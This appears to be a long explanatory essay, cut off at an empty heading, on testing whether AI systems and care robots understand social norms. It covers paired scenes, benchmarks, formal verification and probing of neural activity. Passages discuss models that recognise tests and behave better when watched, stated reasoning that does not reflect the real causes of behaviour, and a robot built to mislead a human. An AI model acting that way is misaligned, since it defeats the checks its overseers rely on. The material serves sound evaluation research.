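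People can be right that a machine understands one kind of situation and then wrongly expect it to understand others. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) argue that we underrate some artificial systems if we treat them as mere tools, but overrate them if we treat them as we treat people. We can assume that a person's beliefs and desires will explain what they do in almost any situation, but for a machine this assumption works only within the domain that its makers designed it for. They therefore recommend an attitude between the two, in which we explain the machine's behaviour by its reasons only inside that domain. People who know how tactful the robot is about tablets will find this hard. The aunt has watched it keep her diabetes from her nephew for a month, so she tells it that she is changing her will, expecting it to keep that from him too.

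## Testing behaviour by changing the situation

A woman trusts a robot with her will because, for a month, she has watched it decline to answer when relatives asked about her tablets. It may have been respecting her wishes, or it may never discuss health with other people, regardless of what she wants. She could quickly find out by telling the robot it may discuss her tablets with her nephew and then having him ask again.

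### Writing a pair of scenes

Paired scenes are two test situations that differ in one morally relevant fact, so that the right response differs. For example, in the first scene, the nephew asks the robot what the tablets are for after his aunt has told it not to tell him. In the second, he asks in the same words and in the same room, but after his aunt has told the robot that he may know. The robot should decline in the first scene and answer in the second.

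A small change of wording can be enough to test whether a model understands a situation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research so that they looked similar but meant something different. In one original scenario, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average moral rating of 2.56, and the language model GPT-4o-mini gave it 3.7. In the reworded version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating dropped to −0.32, but the model's rose slightly to 3.81.

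It's easy to change too much at once. In February 2026 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in language models. One of its examples is a father who donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. This superficially resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different. *Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, turns the example into two cases. In one, the father insists on sleeping with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everybody knows and consents. A model that condemns the first and accepts the second might be responding to the sex, the secrecy or the missing consent. To find out which, a tester would need separate pairs that each change only one of these.

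A model can also get the answer from the wording alone. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of phrases that have the same total length and differ by one to three tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes). Of its 225 pairs for human rating, 89 were moral, 96 were about other norms and 40 were only descriptive. With such controls, researchers can tell whether a model responds to the moral difference or to any difference. The study's researchers also chose the pairs by a rule that didn't depend on the models' answers, so they couldn't favour pairs that gave the result they wanted.

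A tester might start with these pairs for the care robot. In each row, the same person asks the robot a question at the bedside, except in rows where the person asking changes.

| Fact that changes | Robot should keep the diagnosis private | Robot should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The aunt has refused | The aunt has agreed |
| Whom she agreed to tell | Only her niece, but her nephew asks | Her nephew, who asks |
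| Role | A visitor asks | A new nurse on duty asks |
| Emergency | A visitor who knows first aid asks while she naps | The same visitor asks while she lies unconscious |
| Topic | Her nephew asks about her tablets | Her nephew asks about lunch |

Different shortcuts fail on different rows. A robot that speaks whenever it finds any consent on file passes the first row but fails the second. A robot that goes quiet around unfamiliar people fails the row with the new nurse.

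### Scoring the pair

A robot that never says anything gets exactly half the scenes right, because silence is right in one scene of each pair, but it never gets both scenes in a pair right. A robot that tells everybody everything gets the same scores. One that decides by tossing a coin can expect to get half the scenes right and a quarter of the pairs. All three do equally well if the tester counts single scenes, but they all do badly if the tester counts only pairs in which both scenes are right.

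Researchers who test vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, already use this kind of scoring. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, describes a test by Xu and colleagues in which a model has to choose the right caption for a first-person video from several that differ by one verb or one noun. A trial counts only if the model gets both right. One model, LaViLa, got 74% of the nouns but only 47% of the verbs. An average of about 60% would not show that it recognises objects much better than what people do with them. A care robot with this weakness would recognise the tablets but might not notice whether the aunt was taking them or refusing them.

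Under strict scoring, one misheard word can make the robot fail a pair. The tester should therefore run each scene several times, and should score people by the same rule before comparing them with the robot. The tester should also record which half of each pair went wrong, because the two errors have different consequences. A robot that wrongly keeps quiet is a nuisance at lunch and dangerous in an emergency, while one that wrongly speaks betrays the residents' trust.

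### Irrelevant details, exceptions and unfamiliar settings

A robot could pass many pairs simply by changing its answer whenever the scene changes. To catch this, the tester also needs to change details that should not affect the answer, such as the visitor's name, the colour of the curtains or the order in which people enter.

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, who helped write the *Nature* roadmap, want tests to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. In an article about the roadmap, UAB Reporter (2026) explains that lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you're planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference to whether deceit is acceptable. A model's judgement should therefore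 take account of the surprise party but not the day.

Deciding which details are irrelevant takes care, though. The day of the week shouldn't affect the care robot's decision unless the aunt consented on Monday and changed her mind on Tuesday. A visitor's accent never matters, but his job does if he is her doctor.

A test that includes an exception to a norm should also check whether the robot recognises when the exception ends. If the test includes an emergency, it should also include the hour afterwards, when the aunt is sitting up with a cup of tea and the visitor asks what the robot told the paramedic. A robot that has learned that an emergency cancels the norm may tell the visitor too.

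Sometimes the robot can't know the right answer yet. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for highlighting the moral features of scenarios in advance and for doing little to check whether a model notices that it needs more information. In the care home, a tester could leave the aunt's consent form half completed. The robot should then ask her privately instead of guessing.

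Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Is a Process* that a system which passed a test without the intended skill often fails when the context changes slightly. Suppose the aunt is on a video call with her nephew when the robot brings her insulin. No visitor is in the room, but the nephew can hear everything. If the robot announces the insulin, the tester should follow up the failure, as Blaha and colleagues recommend, to find out whether the robot missed the face on the screen or saw the nephew and didn't count him as a visitor.

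### Prediction, goals, explanation and design

*Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) argues that understanding goes beyond good performance. Knowing which things go together is often enough for prediction, but a system that doesn't grasp why its knowledge held in old situations has no systematic way to adapt it to new ones. The paper proposes four kinds of test and illustrates them with electronic circuits, but they also suit the care robot.

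- *Prediction.* The tester asks what will happen if the robot mentions the insulin. The tester can also ask the question backwards. If the aunt was cheerful before her nephew's visit and upset afterwards, what might somebody have said?
- *Achieving a goal.* The robot has to get her to take her tablets before lunch without letting her nephew learn what they are for.
- *Explanation.* The robot has to pick out the causes that matter, not print out everything it knows.
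- *Creation or recreation.* The robot has to design something that works by the same principle, such as a way for the night staff to pass on medical news in a shared room.

Bieger and Thórisson illustrate what an explanation should pick out with an AND gate, a circuit that gives an output only if both of its inputs are on. If one input was on all along, a proper explanation of the output mentions the other, which has just come on. The same applies to explanations involving the privacy norm. If the aunt has withheld her consent all week and the robot breaks off in the middle of a sentence about insulin, the best answer to "Why did you stop?" is that her nephew walked in.

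They think a system without understanding might pass some of these tests but is unlikely to pass them all. Almost no AI system could explain itself when they wrote, but today's chatbots can, so a tester has to ask for explanations that no one could have stored in advance.

Hills lists six abilities that go with understanding why something is right or wrong, and they are a good source of such items. To test whether the robot can *follow* an explanation, a nurse tells it that the aunt wants to break the news to her nephew herself after his exams. The tester then asks what the robot should say if he calls from the examination hall, and whether it may tell him after his exams if she still hasn't spoken to him. The nurse's explanation implies the answers to both questions but doesn't state them.

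We can test whether the robot can *give* an explanation by having it explain the norm to a trainee who has never heard of it. The trainee then has to handle several new scenes using only that explanation. If she gets them wrong and other trainees do well after a nurse's explanation, the robot's explanation probably left out something important.

The tester can use a pair of scenes to see whether the robot can *draw the conclusion in a similar case*. Another resident is planning to move to a different home, and his daughter asks the robot why there are brochures on his table. In one scene he has asked the robot to keep his plans private, and in the other he has asked it to tell her. Neither scene is about health, so a rule about diagnoses would not help the robot.

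### What recent tests have found

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 1,853 questions about first-person videos of daily activities. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of keeping a safe distance conflicts with the norm of helping. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and then the best of five justifications. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

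Scoring both parts together changed the ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right action more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 60.2% against 58.9%, but got both parts right only 50.0% of the time. When the researchers withheld the video, Gemini's score fell to 22.1%, so it wasn't getting its answers from the wording of the questions. The researchers had already removed questions that a model could answer without seeing anything. They attributed over 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

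*NormGym* (November 2026) tests whether agents can complete a task while respecting norms about access, procedure, coordination and allocation. People did this 88.0% of the time. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, did it at most 55.3% of the time, although it completed the task about 96% of the time. A planning program that ignored norms completed every task but broke norms every time, so scoring only task completion would have ranked it first.

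A language model that already knew the norms succeeded 90.7% of the time in *NormGym*, slightly more than people did. This suggests that the models mainly struggled to work out the norms, rather than to follow them. That would fit the high scores in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), where GPT-4o, a much older model than Claude Opus 5, reasoned correctly on 98.75% of text items and 92.5% of images. That study covered only five norms, and the models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms.

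*LUDIUS* (2026), also from November, tests models in the role of a household robot and offers the closest robot equivalent of paired scenes. The researchers took 11 episodes and reversed the relevant house rules, so that what had been right became wrong. They tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and concluded that models can adjust their behaviour to household rules. But every model receives those rules in its instructions. A model that passes is using the rules, which a robot with a fixed habit can't do, but the test doesn't establish whether the model understands why a household would want them.

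A good score in another field is a poor substitute for tests like these. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science fail to predict how well models reason about moral questions. A score for "moral competence" may not mean what a buyer expects either, because MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks define the term differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do.

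### How scores mislead

Language models train on so much of the internet that their training data probably includes most published moral questions, along with commentary on the answers. This may explain the result about the debts, where GPT-4o-mini rated the reworded version as if it still described someone sensible who pays what they owe. Chen and colleagues note that even the best models overfit to popular benchmarks and perform poorly when the data shift slightly. The manager should therefore write new scenes, keep them private, and replace any that the robot's makers have seen.

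Models can also be sensitive to wording. UAB Reporter cites research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish article about the same roadmap, adds that reordering the sentences can change a model's answer.

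This can make a model look worse than it is. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that some recent papers overstate how badly models do, because open-ended questions don't bring out everything a model can say. When the researchers had models write marking schemes for moral cases, as people had done, the models' schemes included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. That is a fair defence of what models know, but it's less reassuring about a care robot, because visitors won't phrase their questions to bring out its best answer.

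Scores can also depend on who sets and marks the answers. In *EgoNormia*, two people checked every question, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. The human score of 92.4% therefore comes from questions that the researchers had selected and edited to get high agreement. *NormAct* (2026), a set of 550 scenarios about unspoken norms, also tested a small model that describes each scene and names the norm that applies. One author marked all the descriptions and judged 67.3% of them accurate, but another marker might have reached a different figure.

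Adding more markers doesn't solve the problem if reasonable people disagree, for example about whether a confused resident's nod counts as consent. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural features of a model's judgements instead of comparing them with a human baseline. This doesn't require an agreed answer, but a robot that consistently told relatives everything might still do well on coherence.

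Paired scenes offer a compromise. Two nurses may disagree about how much the robot should tell a worried daughter but agree that it should tell her more if her father has asked it to. The manager can ask residents, relatives and staff separately whether the changed fact should make a difference, before they see what the robot did. She can then leave out the pairs they disagree on, or list those pairs separately, since the robot will meet such cases anyway.

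### When the model recognises the test

A robot may behave differently in a test if it can tell that it is being tested. New questions don't prevent this, because the robot can recognise a test from other clues, such as five nephews asking about tablets in one morning or a resident named "Patient A". Pairs of test cases don't prevent it either, because a robot that knows how testers want it to behave can get both cases right and still be careless outside the test.

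The manager can make the scenes harder to recognise as tests. With the residents' agreement, she could place an actor with an invented illness on the ward for a week and spread the scenes among ordinary conversations. She could also run the same pairs of scenes as an announced test. If the robot is much more discreet in the announced test, then that test overstates how discreet it is when it doesn't know it is being tested. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the robot may have recognised both as tests.

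### Stated reasons are behaviour too

If you ask the robot why it kept quiet, it may say that the aunt hadn't consented. It produces that answer in much the same way as it produced its reply to the nephew. The answer is useful evidence, but the stated reason may not be why the robot kept quiet.

*EgoNormia* gave each model the action it had chosen, then asked it to pick a justification. A model that picked well had found a good reason for an action it had already chosen, which doesn't show that the reason guided the choice. Rezaei and colleagues say that they don't examine the models' internal states.

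Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers cautioned in their 2026 reports that this reasoning may be incomplete or may not reflect what drove the model's behaviour. Training rewards models partly for producing text that people approve of, and a model can learn to write acceptable reasons without learning to act on them. Factors that never appear in the text may also influence its behaviour.

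The people who mark the reasons need checking as well. In *A moral Turing test*, a study from Google DeepMind, participants agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had written them. Length and typing errors also affected their agreement. Markers should therefore not know whether a nurse or a robot gave an explanation, and should check it against a list of relevant facts they wrote beforehand.

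A tester can check the robot's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the robot says it kept quiet because the aunt hadn't consented, the tester repeats the scene with her consent. If the robot still keeps quiet, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. The tester can also change something the robot didn't mention, such as how friendly the visitor is. If the robot tells friendly visitors more but always gives consent as its reason, the explanation leaves out part of the cause.

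A robot that passes both checks might still be relying on a substitute, like the robot that followed the tick box on the consent form. A tester who suspects this can tick the box when a resident has refused and see whether the robot follows the box or the refusal. But she can only test for substitutes she thinks of, and she can't tell from the robot's answers which ones she has missed.

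## Inspecting norms written into a robot

An engineer who can open a robot's files may quickly find what it uses in place of understanding, which a tester who can only ask it questions may never think to look for. Olson distinguishes *explainability*, how well a system can give readable justifications for its output, from *inspectability*, how well people can examine its internal state and find the true path from input to output. A chatbot that gives a fluent reason for everything may be explainable without being inspectable.

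A robot is easiest to inspect if it stores its norms and beliefs as statements that people can read. A belief here is a stored statement that the program treats as true. Arnold and Scheutz had something like this in mind when they asked for verification instead of a moral Turing test. The care home manager could ask to see the privacy norm, but she would need to know what it should contain.

### What the norm has to contain

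Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. The demand separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do expect each other to queue for it. By this definition, a robot that runs the instruction "don't mention diagnoses" represents a norm only if it also has some record that people in the home follow the instruction and expect it of one another.

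The context of a norm needs as much care as the action. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. Norms also differ in strength, from things people frown upon to things they forbid. Malle and colleagues therefore write a norm as D(A, C), a number for an action A in a context C. The number is 0 if the action is prohibited, 0.5 if it is optional and 1 if it is required. A range around the number can express how widely people follow the norm.

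If A is mentioning a resident's diagnosis, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not", the care robot's norm looks like this:

D(A, visitor ∧ ¬consent ∧ ¬emergency) = 0

D(A, visitor ∧ consent ∧ ¬emergency) = 0.5

D(A, visitor ∧ emergency) = 1

The first line is the prohibition. The second permits the robot to speak but doesn't require it to, since the aunt may be happy for her nephew to know about her diabetes but not want to hear about it over lunch. The third requires the robot to speak.

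A careful reader can find two mistakes in these lines. "Emergency" includes a kitchen fire, so the robot would have a duty to announce the aunt's diabetes to her visitors during one. "Consent" isn't limited to the people she agreed to tell, so if she gave permission to tell her niece, the robot could also tell her nephew. The engineer can correct both mistakes by replacing "emergency" with "this resident needs urgent medical help" and "consent" with "this resident has agreed that everyone in earshot may know".

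An engineer could also leave out the third line and give the robot a separate, stronger norm to help people in danger. Malle and colleagues propose that a robot facing a conflict should make its violations as minor as possible overall, where breaking a stronger norm is more serious. This could cover emergencies that nobody listed, but it would be harder to check than a written exception because the manager would have to review the strength of every norm that might conflict with this one.

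The norm also needs links to other norms. Malle and colleagues suggest a network in which a link gives the probability that two norms become active in the same context, though they say little is known about how people's norms are organised. Such a link would activate the norm against lying along with the privacy norm in the robot that told the nephew his aunt's tablets were vitamins. The robot would still need a way to satisfy both norms, such as telling him to ask his aunt.

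A robot may have to learn some of its norms on the ward, and prohibitions are hard to learn by watching. In a month with the nurses, the robot might never hear one mention a diagnosis to a visitor, but it couldn't tell from this whether doing so was forbidden or just uncommon. Disapproval would reveal the prohibition, but only after somebody had broken it. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend starting the robot with a set of norms and letting it update them from instruction, from people's behaviour and its consequences, and from approval and disapproval.

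They also point out that most learning methods available in 2019 taught a machine how to behave without giving it any representation of a norm. A machine trained this way can't state what it has learned or recognise that two norms conflict. The manager should therefore ask whether anything the robot learns on the ward goes back into the readable file. If it doesn't, she may be reading norms that the robot no longer follows.

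### How context enters the robot's reasoning

A norm stored in a file has no effect until a program uses it. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called JUNO that reasons about what is permissible as circumstances change. Its stored values and goals form its *ethical encoding*. A context is a logical formula, such as "it is night and people are awake", that acts as a *guard*. When the formula is true, JUNO makes a specified set of changes to the encoding.

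The simplest example is a system that saves electricity in a house. Having a light off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people don't need to see. The system turns a light off if the total is above zero. In the evening the total would be 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night it is 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off. During the day people can see without the light, so the total is also 1 and the light goes off.

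JUNO repeats a cycle of six steps.

1. It adds what its sensors report to its beliefs and deletes earlier perceptions that no longer hold.
2. It infers further beliefs from stored rules.
3. It returns to a default encoding and applies the changes for every context whose guard is now true.
4. It passes the result to an ethical reasoner, which works out which actions are permissible. JUNO picks one of them, or does nothing if there are none.
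5. It carries out the action.
6. It deletes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation it has now met.

The nephew's arrival at his aunt's bedside would add "visitor" to the robot's beliefs, making the first line of the privacy norm apply. The reasoner would then rule out mentioning the diabetes. When he leaves, the belief disappears and the next cycle starts from the default encoding, so nobody has to cancel the prohibition.

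JUNO requires that two contexts that can occur together never assign different values to the same action, so the first line of the norm has to include "no emergency". Without those words, the norm would assign the same action both 0 and 1 when the aunt collapses in front of her nephew.

JUNO also treats anything that isn't among its beliefs as false. If the aunt's consent form goes missing, a care robot built this way acts as if she hasn't consented and keeps quiet. But if its camera misses the nephew in the armchair, it acts as if there is no visitor and talks about her insulin. The manager could find this risk in the design before the robot disclosed anything.

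Dennis and colleagues tried two ethical reasoners in a simulated smart home. The utilitarian one adds up values, so when the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television, it turns on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian one forbids using a person merely as a means, so it won't turn on the console to let the parent watch television, but it will to let the parent wrap Christmas presents, because the children benefit from those. The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, so on a quiet evening it is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. The researchers therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian one allowed.

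The different treatment of television and presents depends on an assumption that children gain nothing when a parent watches television. Dennis and colleagues admit that this is debatable. Because the assumption is written down, a parent who dislikes the robot's decision can find the assumption and change it.

### What a proof covers

Readable rules also make formal proof possible. A *model checker* is a program that goes through every possible run of a system and checks whether a given statement holds in all of them. If the statement fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a particular sequence of events that leads to the failure. Dennis and colleagues proved this statement about both versions of their smart home:

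□(B(fire) ⟹ ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". B(fire) means the program believes there is a fire, and D(evacuate) means it has attempted to evacuate the house. So whenever the program believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation.

The care home manager would want something like this:

□(B(visitor) ∧ ¬B(consent) ∧ ¬B(emergency) ⟹ ¬D(mention))

If a nurse later edited the norms and accidentally broke this property, the checker could show her how a breach would happen. Paired scenes can't give this assurance because they cover only the combinations a tester tries.

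The proof about fires holds even if the smoke detector is broken and the house burns down, because it starts from the program's beliefs. It also holds if the door jams, because it shows only that the program will make an attempt. It sets no deadline either, so a care robot that told the paramedic about the diabetes too late to help the aunt would still satisfy a statement of the same form.

The proof also doesn't show that the norm is right. Suppose the home's directors decide that whoever pays a resident's fees counts as having her consent. The checker would prove just as easily that the robot obeys this rule. Dennis and colleagues ask whose ethics such a system captures and whom its makers leave out when they consult people. They also warn that the same techniques could encode unethical behaviour, though they think clear encodings make this harder to get away with.

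### Winfield's robots

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues built and tested a small robot with a *consequence engine*, which simulates the robot's possible actions before it chooses one. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the scenario, in which a person is walking towards a hole. The suggested scores for an outcome are 0 if the person is safe, 4 if they collide with the robot and 10 if they fall into the hole. If all its actions are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least bad for the person, even if that means bumping into them.

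Other robots played the people. With one "person", the robot diverted it from the hole every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, which of the two moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them. The failures don't show that the robot had the wrong rule, because it may have had no way to save both.

Dennis and colleagues then rewrote the engine so that a model checker could examine it, and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. For each of the two people, they proved the weaker claim that if the robot believes the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen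 in.

They hadn't necessarily expected the statement to hold for both people, since a robot that sees two people in danger at once has to choose. It held because whenever both people walked towards the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so there was no safe path and the statement didn't apply. A different rule for the robot's first move would have changed the result. Someone who read only the theorem could easily have concluded that the robot can rescue two people at once.

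The proof also covered only the rewritten program, not the one that had controlled the robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the rewrite replaced numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad an outcome was and who suffered it. A manager who receives a certificate for her robot should ask whether it covers the program running on the ward.

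Later experiments showed how much can depend on one line of a program. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two humanoid robots, one of which played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, an assistant, knew the answer. It predicted where the "human" was heading and compared five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. Each predicted outcome had a value for the human and a value for the assistant, and one line combined them into a total q:

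- ethical: q = q(human)
- competitive: q = q(assistant)
- aggressive: q = −q(human)

The ethical assistant pointed out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. The competitive assistant went to the correct button itself. The aggressive assistant did nothing when the human was making a mistake and pointed to the wrong button when the human was about to choose correctly.

All three versions had the same representations of the human's destination, the correct button and the effect of pointing. An inspector who checked only those representations would have passed the aggressive assistant as well as the ethical one. She also has to find the state that determines how much weight the human's interest gets, which she can read in a single line of this program.

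*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a further version, from 2018, that used Asimov's laws of robotics. Its engine ran every few seconds and only ruled out actions. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield says that his robot does reason about ethics, because it simulates consequences and applies rules to them. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie", meaning that it can't choose its own rules or justify its decisions afterwards, whereas Véliz's zombies lack feeling. An engineer can still find the reason for each decision in the robot's scores, which isn't possible with a fluent chatbot, even though the chatbot can offer explanations.

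### Whether people supply the meaning

Someone has to read the file, and Cohen and Beal (1999), in *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, think this reveals a deeper problem, which they call a "semantic illusion". We give a program inputs that mean something to us, get back outputs that mean something to us, and conclude that the inputs mean something to the program. In their view, a medical program that answers "meningitis" to "stiff neck" and "headache" is a scratchpad for its users. They are criticizing "conventional functionalism", and by functionalism they mean the view that a system understands to the extent that it produces the right outputs. That view is closer to an ability-based account than to the functional account.

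They also have a practical objection. If all the meanings belong to people, only people can check whether the program's conclusions make sense, and this takes a lot of work. They would prefer a machine with "natural semantics", which learns meanings and checks its results for itself. For example, a robot might plan to reach an object by turning its wheels in opposite directions. When it tries this, it spins on the spot and discovers without being told that the plan doesn't work.

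Cohen and Beal concede that for any particular task, a determined engineer could supply by hand whatever a machine would learn naturally. They doubt there are enough engineers to do this for everything people understand, but one privacy norm in one care home is a much smaller job. Their own robot was also far from being able to learn a norm. It recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second and learned without supervision to group experiences such as bumping into a wall. But it had no concept of a wall and couldn't represent who did what to whom, which is most of what a norm about secrets involves.

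Roy (2005), in *Semiotic Schemas*, takes the objection seriously but still designs many of the robot's representations himself. He shares the intuition that a robot's belief should match the situation it is about, and says that he can verify this match as the designer. The cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard calls this "designer semantics", and it is close to what human verification requires. Roy wants to explain the match instead of assuming it. For a robot to have a grounded belief that a cup is on the table, the cup must have caused the belief, and the belief must support predictions about the cup that depend on the robot's actions. The robot can then compare these predictions with what it senses.

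This lets Roy answer the objection that designers are still describing the world for the machine. His definition restricts how beliefs arise, how the robot tests them and how it keeps them up to date, but not who designs their format. His robot Ripley could keep track of the objects on a table after looking away and back, and it updated its records when a person moved one.

The care robot's belief that a visitor is present could pass Roy's test, because the nephew causes it and it supports the prediction that somebody will answer if the robot says hello. The robot's belief that the aunt consented is less likely to pass, because it comes only from a nurse's record. Roy says that if one agent merely tells another about a cup, the second agent's belief isn't directly grounded. He doesn't require every belief to be directly grounded, but he sets social and abstract subjects aside, so his framework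 doesn't settle what would ground a belief about consent.

Designer-supplied meaning mainly threatens one of the five conditions on an internal state, that the state can be wrong. Engineers can check the other four by measuring what the consent marker tracks and following what the program does with it. But the marker can be wrong about consent only if it is about consent, and not just about whatever the nurse typed. Training might give a robot's marker the purpose of tracking consent, as Mollo and Millière argue. A robot whose norms people wrote by hand has no such history, so although it is the easiest to verify, it is also the most open to the objection that its meaning is derived.

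One can reply that a purpose given by a designer is enough. An artificial heart valve gets its job from engineers, and it can still fail at it. Anyone who finds this unconvincing in the case of meaning can also require, along Roy's lines, that the robot compare its predictions with what happens. Before the nephew's visit, the robot could predict from the record that the aunt is still happy for him to know, and ask her. If she says no, it would delete the belief and report the record as wrong. It would then treat the record as evidence about her wishes, and people could verify this from its program. None of the six steps in JUNO's cycle makes such a comparison, but an engineer could add one that does.

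### Written norms for a robot that runs on a language model

A manager can give a language model a readable norm by writing it in the model's instructions, as the researchers did with house rules in the LUDIUS tests. But she is then reading what went into the model, not the internal state that guides its reply. The instruction is more like a notice on the staffroom wall than the value line in Winfield's assistant. It probably has some effect, as the NormGym results suggest, but she can't tell from reading it whether a persistent visitor could talk the robot out of following it.

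A proof is also much harder to get. A model checker can go through all eight true-or-false combinations of "visitor", "consent" and "emergency", but not everything that people might say to the robot in a year.

Engineers could have the language model turn what the robot sees and hears into statements such as "visitor" and "consent", and have a program like JUNO decide what the robot may do. People could then read the norm and prove that the decision follows it. But the language model would still have to recognise that "time for your insulin" counts as mentioning a diagnosis. And if the aunt sighs and says, "Oh, tell him what you like, he never listens anyway", the language model would determine whether the robot records that as consent without using a rule that anyone wrote.

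## Inspecting what a neural network has learned

If a language model decides whether the aunt's sigh counts as consent, it has no written rule that anyone can inspect. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model's outputs improved, and whatever it learned about consent is somewhere in those numbers. An engineer can't read it directly from them, but she can find out by experiment whether the model has an internal representation of consent.

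A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. These lists are the model's internal activity. One of the smaller models researchers have studied has 16 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers. The engineer wants to know whether the activity at some layer carries information about consent, and whether the robot uses that information.

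### Training a probe

She starts by writing a few hundred scenes. In half of them the resident has agreed that the visitor may know her diagnosis, and in the other half she hasn't. The engineer labels the scenes, runs the model on each, and saves the activity at every layer. She then trains a probe on most of the scenes and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*:

p = σ(w · h + b)

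Here h is the list of activity values and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w · h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The result, p, is the probability the probe gives to "she agreed". Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as well as possible.

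The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity. If the activity moves along it, p goes up. Engineers can find a similar direction without training anything, by subtracting one average from another:

v = (average h when she agreed) − (average h when she didn't)

They then scale v so that its length is 1.

### Comparing the probe with a control

A probe may get 95% of new scenes right for reasons other than the model's grasp of consent. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which just measure what is there. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compare them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

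They propose training a second probe on arbitrary labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how this works for parts of speech. A probe may label "walk" as a verb because the activity registers its role in the sentence, or because the probe has memorised that "walk" goes with "verb". To find out how much memorising it can do, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabel all the texts accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective throughout. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels and compute

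selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the control labels, its selectivity is the difference, 35 points. If it scores 90% on the control labels instead, its selectivity is only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe has used the relevant structure or some spurious feature. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

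But a probe can do well on random labels without being flawed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests in the paper had suggested it was the most selective probe. The paper attributes the contradiction to the method's assumption that the model's activity contains nothing that helps predict random labels. The activity does contain information about which word the model is reading, which is enough to look up the word's random label.

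It therefore helps to choose control labels that target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when the researchers patched them in elsewhere. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state came. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

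In the care home, the obvious shortcut for a probe is to recognise the resident. This could work well if the aunt refuses in most of the engineer's scenes and her neighbour agrees in most of his. To test for it, the engineer can shuffle the labels among the aunt's scenes, do the same for every other resident, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the real probe does much better than the control, it must be separating the aunt's refusals from her agreements.

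### Adding and removing a direction

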